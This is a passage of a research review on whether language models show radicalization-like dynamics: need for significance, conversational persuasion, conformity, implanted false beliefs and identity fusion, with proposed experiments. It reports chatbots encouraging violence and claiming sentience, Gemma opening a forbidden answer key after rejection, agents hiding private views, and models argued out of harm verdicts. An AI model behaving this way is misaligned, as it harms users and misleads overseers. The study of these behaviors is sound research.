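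Anthropic's experiments on preferences come closest to showing an influence across topics. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. But adding a vector changed how attractive one particular option was. A need would begin with the model's own situation and make many different options attractive because they satisfied that need.

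Researchers also disagree about what such vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method can't distinguish an emotion from the kind of situation in which people usually feel it. The "desperate" vector might represent a situation in which the deadline is near and nothing has worked. Williams argues that current experiments don't separate states that work like pleasure or displeasure from preferences, value judgments and role-play. In one study he reviews, Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation was nicer, without being in any particular state.

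Rejection therefore strengthens some internal states in models, and these states sometimes occur alongside worse behavior. None of these experiments found a state with all four properties of a need, and none separated the effect of losing other people's respect from the effect of ordinary failure.

### Talk of significance in real conversations

In some harmful conversations, chatbots often describe the user or the conversation as significant. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the messages with 28 codes written by the researchers, who checked a sample of 560. One code, for messages that gave grand, historical or cosmic significance to the user or the conversation, applied to 37.5 percent of the chatbots'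 messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

These figures don't describe ordinary use. The participants volunteered because of their bad experiences, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The labeling was also imperfect, since Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 percent of the sample.

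Significance-quest theory fits the users in these conversations better than the chatbots. A chatbot that calls someone's theory historic offers them a chance of glory, supplies a narrative, and acts as a network with one member. According to the Stanford summary of the study, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of the cases in which users expressed violent thoughts, and discouraged it in a sixth. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages about grand significance, although users who were already absorbed may have prompted more of those messages.

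None of this shows that the chatbot wants to matter. It was mostly telling users that they mattered, and a model can learn to do that because people like hearing it. Claims about the chatbot's own importance are more relevant. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages, and one wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." They were 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. If chatbots had a need to matter that grew with loss, such claims should follow a slight, but here they became more likely after affection. Under the theory, a chance to gain significance can also start the quest, but the simpler explanation is that the chatbot went along with the story the user wanted.

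Researchers could run a first test on the existing logs. They could find messages in which users dismissed the chatbot as a mere program, then count how often it claimed to be special in the next few replies and whether it did so less after the user apologized. But users choose when to be dismissive, so only an experiment could show that the slight caused the change.

### A significance-loss experiment

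Psychologists study exclusion with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes a version in which brief exclusion made people feel angry and hurt even though they knew the game was simulated. Descriptions of Cyberball are probably in language models' training data, so it would be a poor test for them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on AI agents and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

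A less recognizable version would have the model write a report with three scripted agents. In the control condition, the agents use the model's contributions and credit it as normal. The other conditions change what happens over the next eight turns. Afterward, the model chooses between two jobs for a different user on a different subject. One job puts its name before a large audience, while the other is anonymous but helps the user more. The table shows how often each explanation predicts the model will choose recognition, compared with the control condition.

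| Treatment | Need to matter | Frustration | Hostile wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agents call the model's correct work worthless | More often | May change | May change |
| They say the same about another agent's work | Same | Same | May change |
| The model's code fails tests that nobody else sees | Same or slightly more often | May change | Same |
| They politely leave out the model's work and credit someone else | More often | Small change | Same |

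Polite exclusion is the most informative treatment because it removes recognition without an insult or a failed task. As in the tests proposed for drift and grievance, the conversations should be equally long, and some runs should use fixed replies from the model. The experiment would need about 300 independent runs per condition to detect a rise in recognition-seeking from 20 to 30 percent of choices with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The runs should cover many scenarios, since repeated runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other.

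In a third of the runs in each condition, the other agents should tell the model before the choice that its work was valuable. Another third should include the same amount of neutral conversation, and the rest should go straight to the choice. If the model has a need to matter, acknowledgment should reduce the desire for recognition and neutral conversation should not. Some runs should also delay the choice by 20 turns while keeping the slight in the context, to see whether the effect lasts.

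The experimenters can test for crowding out by varying how much more the anonymous job helps the user. If only the model's preference for recognition has grown, it should choose recognition more often at every level but still respond to how much the user loses. If its other preferences have weakened, its choices should depend less on the user's loss. A separate choice with a downside but no recognition would show whether the model has become careless in general, as the steered Qwen did.

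To reach the mechanistic grade, researchers would need a direction in the activations that distinguishes respected characters from disregarded ones. They would have to derive it from separate stories and control for failure, sadness and insulting language. They could then apply the usual three tests, with exclusion as the cause and recognition-seeking on new topics as the behavior. They should also record the model's position on the Assistant Axis, because belittling a model might just push it out of the Assistant persona and into a character that craves attention.

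Testing the rest of the theory would make sense only if the model did seek recognition. The experimenters could then give some models a narrative in which sabotaging a rival earns admiration, and others a narrative in which helping the rival does. Significance-quest theory predicts that exclusion would increase sabotage under the first narrative and helping under the second.

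## Persuasive conversation and its effects on a model's opinions and actions

In significance-quest theory, a narrative and a network can turn a need for respect into support for violence, and people usually encounter both through conversation. Conversation also changes what language models say, and researchers can study this without deciding whether models have needs. Research on people suggests caution when interpreting these changes, because talking someone into an opinion rarely gets them to act on it.

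### Opinion and action in people

McCauley and Moskalenko describe radicalization with two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a political cause at its base, followed by people who sympathize with it, people who think it justifies violence, and, at the top, people who feel a personal duty to take part in that violence. The action pyramid has people who do nothing for the cause at its base, followed by legal activists, people who break the law, and, at the top, terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and moving up in one doesn't require moving up in the other.

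Psychologists found long ago that attitudes predict behavior poorly, especially extreme behavior. In surveys, as many as 91 percent of college students report having had homicidal thoughts, but very few ever act on them. Behavior also depends on means and opportunity. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had preached jihad online for months but did not act on it until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

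The hardest cases for McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramid model are lone attackers whose beliefs seem to lead straight to violence. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that such people challenge their model, and suggest that strong emotion can move someone from opinion to action.

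Critics object that the model doesn't explain what moves people up the action pyramid if their opinions don't. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, prefer the Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective model, which Khalil and colleagues developed. It places a person on a graph whose horizontal axis runs from opposing ideological violence to supporting it, and whose vertical axis measures involvement in such violence. Repeated assessments track how the person's position changes, and involvement can increase before support does. This seems to have happened with the man who killed 86 people with a truck in Nice in 2016. He had been planning the attack for up to a year but showed signs of religious radicalization only in the last two weeks.

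The corrective model also gives its two axes, attitudes and acts, different causes. Poverty, discrimination and state repression affect whole communities and mainly shape attitudes. Taking part in violence requires individual incentives, such as revenge, status or money. Recruiters and online communities can encourage extreme attitudes, while access to weapons or accomplices matters more for acts.

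Interviews with former extremists fit this account. In one study that Bastiaens and colleagues describe, 87 percent of the 30 interviewees who had used violence had supported it, as had 76 percent of the 99 who had not used it. Because the violent group was so small, the true difference could be anywhere from nothing to about 25 points, so beliefs may still matter somewhat. Another study found that convicted terrorism offenders' beliefs and actions had changed independently of each other, and that their actions depended more on group processes, opportunities and rewards than on how strongly they believed at the time. Both studies rely on people's memories of their own motives.

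If these psychological models also describe language models, arguments should change a language model's stated opinions more than its actions, while incentives and opportunities should mainly change its actions. But the gap between opinion and action may be smaller in language models. People with radical opinions hold back partly because acting on them is difficult and dangerous. An agent that can already send emails and run code needs no weapon or accomplice and can't go to prison, so its training and instructions are the main things that could stop it from acting on an opinion.

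### Radicalizing simulated people

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* tests whether one agent can make another agent's opinions more extreme. The researchers built 3,309 personas, each from one respondent's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey in the United States. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, played each persona, and another instance of the same model played an influencer.

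The influencer first chatted with the persona until it identified a belief the persona considered important, such as the belief that a satisfying job improves well-being. The persona then picked the belief it cared about least from a list of ten, which included beliefs that mountains are more inspiring than beaches and that tea is more relaxing than coffee. The influencer tried to make the persona more extreme about the important belief in the resonance condition and about the unimportant one in the persuasion condition. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

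The conversations lasted 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war for the belief. They kept these exchanges out of the conversation to prevent them from influencing later replies.

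To compare the two conditions, the researchers calculated a difference-in-differences for each measure:

Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

R is the average score in the resonance condition and P the average in the persuasion condition. U marks conversations in which the influencer could use any tactic, and C marks the controls. Suppose that after 15 turns, personas rate an important belief 4.6 out of 5 when the influencer pushes it and 4.0 in the control, and an unimportant belief 2.3 when the influencer pushes it and 2.0 in the control. Resonance has then added 0.6 and persuasion 0.3, so Δ is 0.3. Comparing 4.6 with 2.3 would be misleading, because most of that gap existed before anyone tried to influence the persona.

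Persuasion raised all six measures above the control, though support for violent protest fell at first in both groups and was slightly higher than in the control only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect on every measure. Its effect on the importance rating is more impressive than it looks, because a belief that already scores 4 out of 5 has little room to rise.

In the resonance condition, most measures rose sharply in the first few turns and then leveled off or fell. The researchers also tried seven tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All worked better than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure.

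Δ was positive from the start of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the personas' stronger preference for the important belief, but both the resonance condition and its control have that preference, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. Either the gap opened within the first few turns, or the two groups differed before the influencer did anything.

The comparison also mixes how firmly a persona holds a belief with what the belief is about. A person might march for better jobs but is very unlikely to march for tea. To separate the two factors, the influencer would have to push the same belief on some personas that care about it and others that don't.

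### What else could explain the rise

The personas may have been copying the influencer's numbers. The influencer's instructions set its feelings at 100 out of 100 toward supporters of the belief and 0 toward opponents, and its commitment at 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. In the controls, the instructions set both feelings at 50 and the commitment at no hours and no money. The questionnaire measured the same quantities in the personas. If the influencer mentioned its figures, a persona that simply moved toward them would look radicalized, and its scores would rise quickly and then level off, as most personas' scores did.

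Copying doesn't fully explain the results. The influencer had the same figures for important and unimportant beliefs, so copying alone gives no reason to expect resonance to work better. The instructions also didn't give the influencer a position on violent protest or war. An influencer with equally extreme opinions but no figures in its instructions would be a better test.

The researchers considered whether the personas were just being agreeable or giving higher numbers in general. Before the conversation, they had asked each persona for a second belief that followed naturally from the important one. The second belief became more extreme along with the first, while the unimportant belief stayed low. This is good evidence against a general rise in the numbers but weaker evidence for a system of beliefs, because some of the pairs are close to paraphrases. One persona's important belief was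 that satisfying jobs improve well-being, and its second was that meaningful work is essential for health and happiness. Anyone playing that character consistently would answer both in the same way.

Some smaller problems affect particular measures. Rewording the question about war changed the results, apparently because the new wording triggered the model's safety training more often. In about 2.5 percent of the resonance conversations, the persona rated supporters of its belief more coldly than opponents, often because one of the agents had confused the two groups. For example, a persona worried about excessive social media use gave its "supporters" 30 and its "opponents" 80, then explained that it respected people who oppose excessive use. Such reversals occurred in 4.3 percent of conversations in which the influencer criticized opponents, which accounts for that tactic's oddly weak effect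 on feelings toward the two groups.

By the end of the resonance conversations, 6 to 8 percent of answers included a reminder that the speaker was an AI with no feelings, time or money. Removing these answers didn't change the overall pattern. The experimenters had asked the model to play a person, so these answers are moves back toward the Assistant persona, and none of the radicalization in this experiment counts as persona drift.

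The results are also weak evidence of how people would respond. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that models given a simple instruction to play a person don't change their beliefs over a conversation the way people do. The design of the simulated person makes a large difference. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) gives its simulated people more detailed experiences to draw on, and its best persuasion method succeeded 37 percent of the time with a DeepSeek model, compared with at least 89 percent on three earlier benchmarks.

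The researchers do not claim to model people, and they got similar results with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a small model playing a character will give more extreme answers when its conversation partner pushes it. The researchers did not give any persona a chance to spend money or attend a protest.

### Debate without personas

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested larger models without assigning them a character. They used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and ran each three times. A model first chose between two opposing statements about a question and, separately, said what it would do in that situation. It then debated a model that disagreed, or listened to one trying to persuade it, for up to ten rounds, and answered again. The table shows how often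 the answers changed. The persuasion columns are for a persuader that relied on facts and data.

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behavior, after debate | Stated belief, after persuasion | Behavior, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

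Claude is the exception, since its behavior changed more often than its stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues attribute part of its resistance to safety training, which led it to refuse many of the risky requests and often to persuade the other model that the requests were harmful.

The persuasion technique affected stated beliefs but not behavior. Claude changed 29.3 percent of its stated beliefs when the persuader appealed to empathy and 15.1 percent when it cited respected leaders, but Claude's behavior changed slightly more often when the persuader cited leaders. For GPT-5 and Claude, the researchers also varied conversation length from two to ten rounds. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in behavior kept growing.

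These percentages count every changed answer, including any that would have changed if the researchers had repeated the question without arguing. Longer conversations can also make models more agreeable, regardless of their content. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks. Adding a user's conversation history made four of five models more likely to agree with that user. For some of the models, unrelated text had a similar effect. Geng and colleagues would have needed neutral conversations of the same length to show that the ten rounds of argument changed the models' behavior, rather than the added text alone.

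### Opinions, decisions and acts

Belief and behavior changed by different amounts, which seems to support the two-pyramid model. But the percentages don't show whether the two changed on the same questions, which is what the models of human radicalization address.

If both measures covered the same questions, at least 15.1 percent of Claude's answers after debate involved a change in behavior without a change in stated belief (40.0 minus 24.9), and at least 14.1 percent of GPT-5's involved the reverse. Claude might have changed its behavior every time it changed its stated belief, or never. Under the two-pyramids model, a change in one should make a change in the other only slightly more likely. Anyone with the original answers could check this by comparing how often behavior changed on questions where the stated belief changed with how often it changed on the rest.

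A more basic problem is that much of the behavior measured in this experiment was also opinion. In one dilemma, artists want to hold a loud street performance without all the permits they need. The researchers measured stated belief by asking the model whether the city should allow it. They measured behavior by telling the model that it was a city official and asking what it would decide, and GPT-5-mini then judged which side the decision supported. Both questions are about what ought to happen, so in McCauley and Moskalenko's terms both answers belong in the opinion pyramid. The willingness to go to war in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* belongs there too, near the top.

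Geng and colleagues came closer to measuring action by giving models simple tools. The models read political books or researched them online instead of debating. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more of its actions (25.6 percent) than its stated political beliefs (13.0 percent), while GPT-5 changed more of its beliefs (13.5 percent) than its actions (10.1 percent).

Even here, an action is hard to interpret. One agent at a simulated border checkpoint denied entry to a business traveler with missing documents. The grading model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an officer who favors open borders might also enforce the document rule.

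It is also doubtful that the content of the books changed the models' opinions. The researchers removed up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics, and the models' stated beliefs still shifted, by amounts that varied but did not consistently decline. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information on a topic. Few people would call it persuasion if a reader's opinion on gun control changed just as much after someone cut the passages on guns. However, the test covered only ten topics, and similarity in wording is a crude measure of relevance, since a passage on liberty might be a strong argument about guns without mentioning them.

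The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective model suggests a better experiment. An agent discusses whether a company may read its employees' private messages, with a partner who either argues for the practice or stays neutral. The agent then gets an unrelated task, such as finding out when a project will finish. The agent can access private messages in every run, but reading them would make the task much quicker in only half of the runs. The corrective model predicts that the argument would mainly increase stated support for reading messages, while the shortcut would mainly increase actual reading, including by agents that still call it wrong. If the argument alone increased both equally, opinion and action would be more closely tied in language models than in people.

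Some evidence suggests that models can act badly without anyone first changing their opinions. In Jhaveri and colleagues' rejection experiments, Gemma opened a forbidden answer key more often after users had rejected its work, although nobody had argued that cheating was acceptable. The researchers didn't ask for Gemma's opinion of cheating before and after the rejections, so it's unclear whether that also changed.

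### Belief and compliance

Social psychologists distinguish private acceptance, or coming to believe what others say, from public compliance, or only going along with it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) connects these with two kinds of influence. Informational influence can change what people believe, because they treat others' judgments as evidence. Normative influence works through people's desire for acceptance and fear of rejection, and it is stronger when others are watching.

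A person who agreed only outwardly will usually say so to a friend afterward. A language model can't be questioned outside the conversation in the same way, because removing the conversation also removes whatever it changed. To test for outward agreement in a model, researchers have to keep the conversation in the context and change the apparent audience. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) does this by comparing two answers that an agent gives to different audiences after the same public discussion.

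Models can publicly express a position that differs from the private one they were assigned. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports 100 simulated group discussions with 20 agents each, 16 of whom were assigned private opposition to a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these opponents failed to oppose the policy in public. Their instructions said that they wanted to fit in and suggested that they were in the minority, but removing both statements only lowered the range to 52 to 92 percent. The automatic scoring counted neutral statements as conforming, yet a comparison with human ratings found that it still underestimated conformity by about 12 percentage points. Because the private opinions came from the prompt, the experiment shows that a model can play someone who hides a belief, but not that the model had a belief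 to hide.

Two studies from October 2026 looked for private views that the experimenters had not simply assigned, with opposite results. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise in their activations, which looks like compliance. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) collects each agent's public position and private answer in every round of a discussion in which someone keeps repeating a false claim. Agents often adopted the claim in private but rarely endorsed it in public.

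Research on people suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Majorities mainly produce public agreement, whereas minorities change private judgments more than public ones. A fair test would present the same false claim to the same model, from one persistent speaker in some runs and from a unanimous group in others, and record the model's public and private answers in each run.

Estimates of a model's beliefs based on its activations also depend on the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones on simple factual questions. They inserted a conversation about AI consciousness into the context. At the start of that conversation, the denial that the model has conscious experiences was on the "true" side, but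 by the end, the claim that it has them was there instead. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been.

When two copies of a model debated each other, the readings flipped back and forth as the model spoke for each side. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Whatever the explanation, a reading taken while a model defends a claim can't show that the model will treat the claim as true afterward.

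### How well a new opinion survives a challenge

A belief ought to affect more than the answer to one question, and it ought to survive some disagreement. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned these expectations into tests. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and checked three things:

- whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
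- whether it held on to the fact under challenge, including a four-turn debate with Claude Sonnet 4
- whether its activations treated the fact like things it already knew

They introduced the false facts either through a persuasive system prompt or by training the model on thousands of invented documents that presented them as true. They also tried editing the weights directly, which worked poorly. Both the prompt and the documents led the model to use the false facts in its tasks, and a standard test of the activations classed most of these facts as true. The two methods differed only when the model was challenged. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger, except when the claim contradicted basic science.

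A persuasive conversation is more like prompting than training, because it changes the model's context but not its weights. The results therefore suggest that an agent could act on an opinion it acquired in conversation until someone disputes it, and then drop it. Such a belief would be shallow by human standards, but it could still do damage if the agent works for hours without supervision.

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, though, and point out that values may be different. A model told that cakes bake at 450°F has plenty of contrary knowledge, but it may have nothing as firm on whether a protest should go ahead without a permit. By the tenth round of a debate, the context may also contain several of the model's own concessions, whereas a system prompt isn't something the model has argued for itself.

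Challenging only a model's new opinion can't show whether that opinion is shallow or the model tends to yield to any objection. Suppose a model adopts a new opinion during a debate, then drops it in 80 percent of runs when another speaker objects. If the same objections, reversed to target its original opinion, make it drop that opinion in only 30 percent of runs, it holds the original more firmly, and its adoption of the new one was mostly compliance. If it drops both 80 percent of the time, it is agreeing with whoever spoke last, and "belief" may be the wrong word for either opinion. No published test of radicalized agents makes this comparison, although *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* proposes challenging the personas afterward as future work.

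A model can also be right to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test for treating every changed answer as excessive agreement, even when the other speaker had given the model a good reason. Geng and colleagues' dilemmas have the same problem. The researchers wrote them to have no obviously correct answer, so nobody can say how many of GPT-5's changes were mistakes.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers agree on a wrong one, and how often it accepts a correct answer from them after making a mistake. All six methods it tested for reducing conformity involved a trade-off between the two. If developers used these methods to make a model harder to radicalize, it would also become harder to correct.

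### Newer models

Models released after GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025, differ widely in how easily another model can persuade them. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had a clear persuasive effect on Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini in two of three settings. The effect also depended on the situation, since in the third setting GPT-5.4 Mini didn't move and the effect on Gemma was negative. Gemini 3.1 had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any setting.

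Sonnet 4.6 was much less independent in YS's group discussions, where 89.5 percent of its agents with private objections didn't voice them. The two results are compatible, since a model can resist one persuader and still avoid disagreeing with a group, especially when it is instructed to fit in. So no single persuadability score would describe the model.

How easily a model is persuaded also depends on which model is persuading it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether models can talk other models out of verdicts, such as whether a text was harmful. Across six reported comparisons, Claude Opus changed the verdicts of models in its own family 62 to 99.5 percent of the time, and those of other models 38 to 67 percent. GPT-5.4 was not consistently more persuasive with its own family. If a company runs many copies of one model, they may therefore persuade each other more than tests with mixed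 models would suggest.

Models also differ from people in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of arguments with records of whether those arguments had changed people's minds. The models' judgments agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. Models gave more weight than people do to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. These differences are evidence against models having a functional counterpart of human persuasion. The lower weight on emotion also fits poorly with McCauley and Moskalenko's view that emotion moves some people from opinion to action.

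A model seems much more likely to adopt a proposed opinion when it is close to the model's present one. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a classic experiment in which people hear a group give the wrong answer before they give their own. All the models tested conformed when the group's answer was close to the one they would have given, and hardly at all when it was far away. Ten other speakers were often no more effective than five. The paper suggests that a few agents could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. The experiment tested only single steps, so it does not show whether the steps would have to come in order (path dependence).

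## Identity fusion and whether a model can merge with a cause or a user

When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact into a model's prompt, the model often gave it up once someone disputed it. Some people, by contrast, become more willing to fight for their group when someone excludes them or contradicts their view of themselves. Psychologists explain this by identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, cause or person in which the personal self stays active and works on its behalf.

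The psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez founded the theory in response to terrorist attacks in their own countries, the United States in 2001 and Spain in 2004. They thought existing theories of group life explained prejudice but not why anyone would die for a group. Swann, Klein and Gómez set out a revised version in 2024 in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*.

### A personal self that stays active

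Psychologists distinguish the social self, made up of memberships such as being Spanish or a Democrat, from the personal self, made up of traits such as being careful or assertive. In classic social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, the more active one self is, the less active the other is. When people are thinking of themselves as group members, they see themselves and other members as interchangeable examples of the group. Later versions of the theory are less strict about this trade-off.

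A fused person keeps both a personal self and a social self. *When group membership gets personal* (2012), the original statement of the theory, describes the border between the two as unusually porous, so that people put their own initiative into acting for the group. Swann and colleagues now stress reciprocal strength as well as oneness with the group, meaning that the person draws strength from the group and also works to strengthen it.

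The standard questionnaire, the Verbal Identity Fusion Scale, covers both. People rate their agreement with seven statements, including "I am one with my group", "I am strong because of my group" and "I make my group strong". The last of these best distinguishes fusion from ordinary identification, because someone who only takes pride in a football club has no reason to think he makes it stronger.

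Gómez, Chinchilla and colleagues (2020), in *Recent advances, misconceptions, untested assumptions, and future research agenda for identity fusion*, argue that fusion is distinct from identification, though some psychologists think the two are the same. They point to experiments in which weakening people's ties to individual members of their group lowered fusion but affected only one part of identification, solidarity. After the 2008 elections in Spain and the United States, people who were fused with a losing party mourned the defeat as their own, while people who only identified with it distanced themselves. Scores on the fusion and identification questionnaires do correlate, at between 0.23 and 0.56.

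People can fuse with things other than groups. Imprisoned jihadists felt more fused with Islam than with Muslims, and most of Donald Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican Party. After a trophy hunter killed a lion named Cecil, fusion with the lion predicted who would give to a conservation charity nine months later. So the theory allows for a bond with a single user or an abstract cause, as it would need to in order to apply to a language model.

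### What a challenge does to fused people

If the border between the personal and social selves is porous, a challenge to the personal self should make fused people defend their group, even when the challenge is unrelated to the group. In experiments published in 2009, researchers gave participants unexpectedly positive feedback about their personal qualities. Such feedback counts as a challenge because people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their self-image is unflattering. After receiving it, strongly fused participants became more willing to fight and die for their group, but weakly fused participants did not.

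In another experiment from the same series, participants first said how they would respond to a physical attack on themselves or on their group. Either question made strongly fused people more willing to fight for the group. In later studies, researchers ostracized some participants for their personal preferences and others for their group membership. Both kinds of ostracism led fused people to endorse more extreme action, become more determined to stay in the group and give more to it.

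Even exercise, such as riding exercise bikes, running sprints or playing dodgeball, led fused high school students to give more money to a group member in need and work harder to race an avatar that represented the group. The effects are also specific to the group a person is fused with. When Spaniards had to answer a version of the trolley problem on instinct, fused participants became more willing to sacrifice themselves for other Spaniards but not for northern Europeans.

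Classic social identity theory predicts that drawing attention to the personal self will weaken devotion to the group, so these results favor fusion theory. The result for flattering feedback is the most informative because anger at an insult can't explain it. It is also harder to explain with significance-quest theory, which can account for the ostracism result (exclusion lowers a person's sense of worth) but doesn't predict the same effect from praise. The main weakness is that participants mostly reported what they would be willing to do, and the actions they did take were small.

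### How strongly fusion predicts extremism

Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023) combined 90 studies, with 106 effects and 36,880 participants, in *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for a group was 0.50, higher than the figures for grievance or anger in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review. The correlation was 0.49 for willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices, 0.61 for extreme collective action such as violent protest, and 0.43 for hostility toward other groups. Correcting for publication bias lowered the overall correlation only to 0.46.

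The results vary a great deal, though. More than 90 percent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The size of those differences is easier to grasp as a range of correlations. Varmann and colleagues analyzed the correlations on a transformed scale, Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A correlation of 0.50 becomes a z of 0.55. The true effects have an estimated variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 0.17, so about 95 percent of them should have a z between 0.21 and 0.89. These values correspond to correlations from about 0.2 to 0.7. The variance estimate is rough, but this range suggests that fusion predicts extremism weakly in some settings and very well in others. Spain supplied 64 of the 106 effects.

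Social identification had an average correlation of 0.37, so fusion seems to be the better predictor. But its advantage was 0.24 in published studies and −0.01 in unpublished ones. When Varmann and colleagues compared only studies that measured both, fusion still had the higher correlation (0.48 versus 0.37), and publication made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.084). There were only 30 such studies, though, so this is weak evidence that publication doesn't matter. The verbal fusion scale also did not significantly outperform the identification scale most often compared with it. Gómez co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the theory can't explain these results.

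Fusion predicts violence mainly when the group seems to be under threat, and among people who think violence is justified. It's unclear how well it predicts action. The criminologist Adam Lankford suspects that fusion relates only to what people say about dying for a group. Gómez and colleagues call this a fair criticism but point to Libya's 2011 revolution, in which frontline fighters were more likely to be fused with their battalion than people who provided logistical support were. The fighting could have come first, though, because sharing the horrors of combat may itself cause fusion.

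### How hard fusion is to undo

In the 2012 version of the theory, fusion was "irrevocable" because giving up the group would mean giving up part of oneself, and people who had done extreme things for a cause would have to face what they had done. The evidence was that people's ranking on the fusion scale stayed fairly stable over several months, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.62. These correlations fall well short of showing that fusion is irrevocable, since a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in later scores unexplained.

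Average fusion with Spain later declined after a corruption scandal in the royal family and two attempts at secession by a prosperous region. Feelings toward fellow Spaniards and willingness to fight and die for the country did not decline. In experiments, people who recalled something that made them question their group felt less fused at that moment, but their usual level of fusion didn't change. Swann and colleagues now say that "irrevocable" was too strong and call fusion resilient.

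Researchers suggest three ways to undo identity fusion: weakening a person's ties to the group, separating the person from it, and offering something else to fuse with. All three have drawbacks. Messages from outsiders that attack an extremist group can increase support for it among the people most at risk. After the Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tamil Tigers, former members who kept in touch with one another held more extreme views than those who did not.

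Persona drift seems much less resilient, given the effect of a single anchoring message in *ContextEcho*. Giving a drifted model information that discredits its new cause would be a closer parallel to the Spanish scandals.

### Hives, swarms and the missing second self

A fused person keeps his own character, but in persona drift another character seems to replace the Assistant, as when a chatbot starts speaking as a prophet and no longer mentions being an assistant.

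The second component in Lu and colleagues' map of personas might seem a better candidate. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it appears to run from collective to individual characters. "Hive", "swarm" and "egregore" (an occult term for a group mind) are near one end in both models, and "teenager", "amateur" and "procrastinator" are near the other. Roles fall in much the same order in the two models (correlation 0.89). Gemma 2 27B has no close match. Its corresponding component runs from informal characters, such as a bartender, to systematic ones, such as a theorist.

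A hive is a bad model of a fused person because its members have no selves of their own. They are closer to the interchangeable group members of classic social identity theory. Measuring personas on a single line also forces the two selves to compete, since a persona can become more collective only by becoming less individual. A fused persona would be strongly both, and might land in the middle. But the undrifted Assistant is also well away from both ends of this component, so a middle position could mean either two strong selves or no particular attachment. Measuring fusion would take two separate directions, one for the character's own traits and one for the cause.

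The label "collective" is also only an interpretation. Lu and colleagues chose it by looking at the roles at each end of the component, and did not test it by steering. Qwen's collective end includes "purist" and "crystalline", and Llama's individual end includes "fool" and "comedian", so the component might equally range from solemn, otherworldly beings to ordinary people who make mistakes.

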